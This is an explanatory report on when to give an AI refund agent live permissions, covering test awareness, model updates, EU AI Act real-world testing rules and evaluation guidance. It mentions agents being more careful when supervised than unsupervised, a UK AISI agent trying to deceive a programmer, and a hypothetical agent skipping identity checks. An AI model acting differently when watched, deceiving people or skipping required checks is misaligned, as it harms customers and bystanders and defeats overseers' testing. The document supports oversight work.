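This supports early access, since real cases contain no signs of a simulation, though they may contain signs of supervision. An agent that reads "awaiting approval" after every refund may be more careful than it will be once approval is no longer required, which is a reason to include some unsupervised refunds before expanding its access.

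If an agent knows it is in a test, a longer sandbox record may add nothing, which also weakens the case for waiting until that record is good enough. UK AISI couldn't say for certain when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world, and called its early analysis "a mixed picture". If a specialist institute can't settle this from full transcripts, most companies shouldn't grant a dangerous permission based on their reading of what an agent believes. They need limits that work whether or not the agent thinks its actions are real.

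### Updates that void earlier results

The 450 clean refunds are evidence only about the version of the agent that was tested. If the shop switches to a new model, it no longer knows the failure rate, even if the new model scores better on public benchmarks. In principle, the same is true if it changes the prompt or adds a tool, although correcting a spelling mistake hardly justifies testing 450 new cases.

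This means gathering live evidence takes more time than it first appears. Suppose the shop changes models every 90 days and each new model spends 38 days in the first two live stages. The agent would then have its full permissions for only 52 of every 90 days. The shop might do better to skip every other update.

Frequent model replacement is an even bigger problem for long waiting periods. If a team needs six months of evidence before granting access but replaces the model every three months, the agent never gets access. The team may then be tempted to let the new model inherit the old one's permissions, which is the most dangerous solution. UK AISI made a similar mistake when it let newer models inherit internet access.

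When the model changes, the shop can reuse the test cases, the spending limits and the comparison between the sandbox and the real services, because they mostly describe the environment. It should still check whether the new agent makes kinds of calls that the comparison didn't include. The simplest safe rule is that permissions expire when the model changes, and the new version starts again in the sandbox before returning to the approval stage.

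### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates tests on real people mainly by specifying who must approve a test and who must agree to take part. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate. The Act exempts most testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 60 covers high-risk systems, such as those for law enforcement or border control. The refund agent is probably not one of them, but an agent that screened the shop's job applicants probably would be. The article applies to tests outside "regulatory sandboxes", which are programmes supervised by public authorities, not isolated computers.

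Article 60 of the AI Act has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, extended the article to AI in several kinds of regulated product. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The conditions for testing such systems on people therefore apply more than a year before most of the rules for selling them.

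The table lists the main conditions of the two articles, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 60* and Holistic AI's *Article 61*, and what a similar rule would mean for the shop.

| Subject | What the law requires | A similar rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The national authority approves a written test plan; 30 days without an answer counts as approval unless national law says otherwise | Someone outside the development team approves each stage |
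| Time limit | Six months, with one possible extension of six months | About 900 refunds at five a day |
| Consent | People agree freely in advance, after learning the purpose, the duration, their rights and how to have a decision reversed | Customers choose between the agent and an employee |
| Withdrawal | People can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can have their data deleted | An employee takes over on request |
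| Oversight | Qualified people with the authority to do so supervise the test | The employee on duty can stop the agent |
| Reversal | People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions | Refunds and emails wait before they take effect |
| Incidents | The provider reports serious incidents, and suspends the test if it can't reduce the harm at once | New cases go back to employees |
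| Damage | The provider is liable under existing EU and national law | The shop compensates the customer |

Police tests are a partial exception to the consent rule. If asking for consent would make the test impossible, police can proceed without it, but the test must not harm the people involved and their data must be deleted afterwards.

The condition on reversal is better suited to a system that makes recommendations than to one that acts. A person can disregard a recommendation to reject a job applicant, but cannot undo a rejection email once the applicant has read it. On a strict reading, an agent that sends such emails could take part in a test only if a person approved each email first.

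Consent also doesn't protect bystanders, so the only way to protect them is to limit what an agent can reach. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* justifies these safeguards by the possible consequences for individuals, but Article 61 requires consent only from participants. The programmer whom UK AISI's agent tried to deceive wasn't a participant, so a consent form would not have protected him.

Asking for consent can also change the results. Customers who agree to deal with an agent may be more patient than those who refuse, so a success rate from volunteers may not hold for everyone. The time limit restricts the evidence further. Six months at five refunds a day gives about 900 cases, and if all of them go well, the failure rate could still be 0.33 percent. A full year would reduce that to about 0.17 percent, so a small trial that meets every legal condition can still provide almost no evidence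 about rare disasters.

Cars, aircraft and some other products have separate rules. Holistic AI's *Article 60a* reproduces a new article that lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of these products. A state that allows them must set up its own framework, keep most of the conditions above and notify the European Commission first. The July law also moved machinery into this group.

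### What guidance and developers say

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), issued in July, is the first best-practice guidance from a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they begin, and to make the test as close to the conditions of use as is practical. For a customer-facing application, this includes the style of interaction and the difficulty of the tasks. It also asks them to check automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample, which would help the shop learn whether its grader misses bad refunds.

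The NAAIMES guidance does not cover evaluating agents or interpreting results, although it says many of its practices apply to agents too. AISI reports that the network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next work. For now, a company can use the guidance to run a better test, but it has to decide for itself what result is good enough to give an agent real access.

Anthropic's published rule for tests that need the internet makes wider access depend on whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. It sets no maximum failure rate. This approach makes sense for a model that could do serious damage in one run, but a failure rate is more useful for a refund agent with capped losses. UK AISI has also changed its default, and staff must now justify internet access for a test.

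Qi and colleagues recommend that release gating, the conditions an agent has to meet before release, cover how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself. Their measures include how often the agent breaks a rule and how often attacks on it succeed. The shop should do the same. Suppose the agent makes 450 correct refunds but skips the identity check in 20 of them. It has met the shop's limit on bad refunds, but only because those 20 customers were who they claimed to be. The shop should keep the agent in the approval stage until it checks every time, or have the refund tool refuse any request without a completed check.
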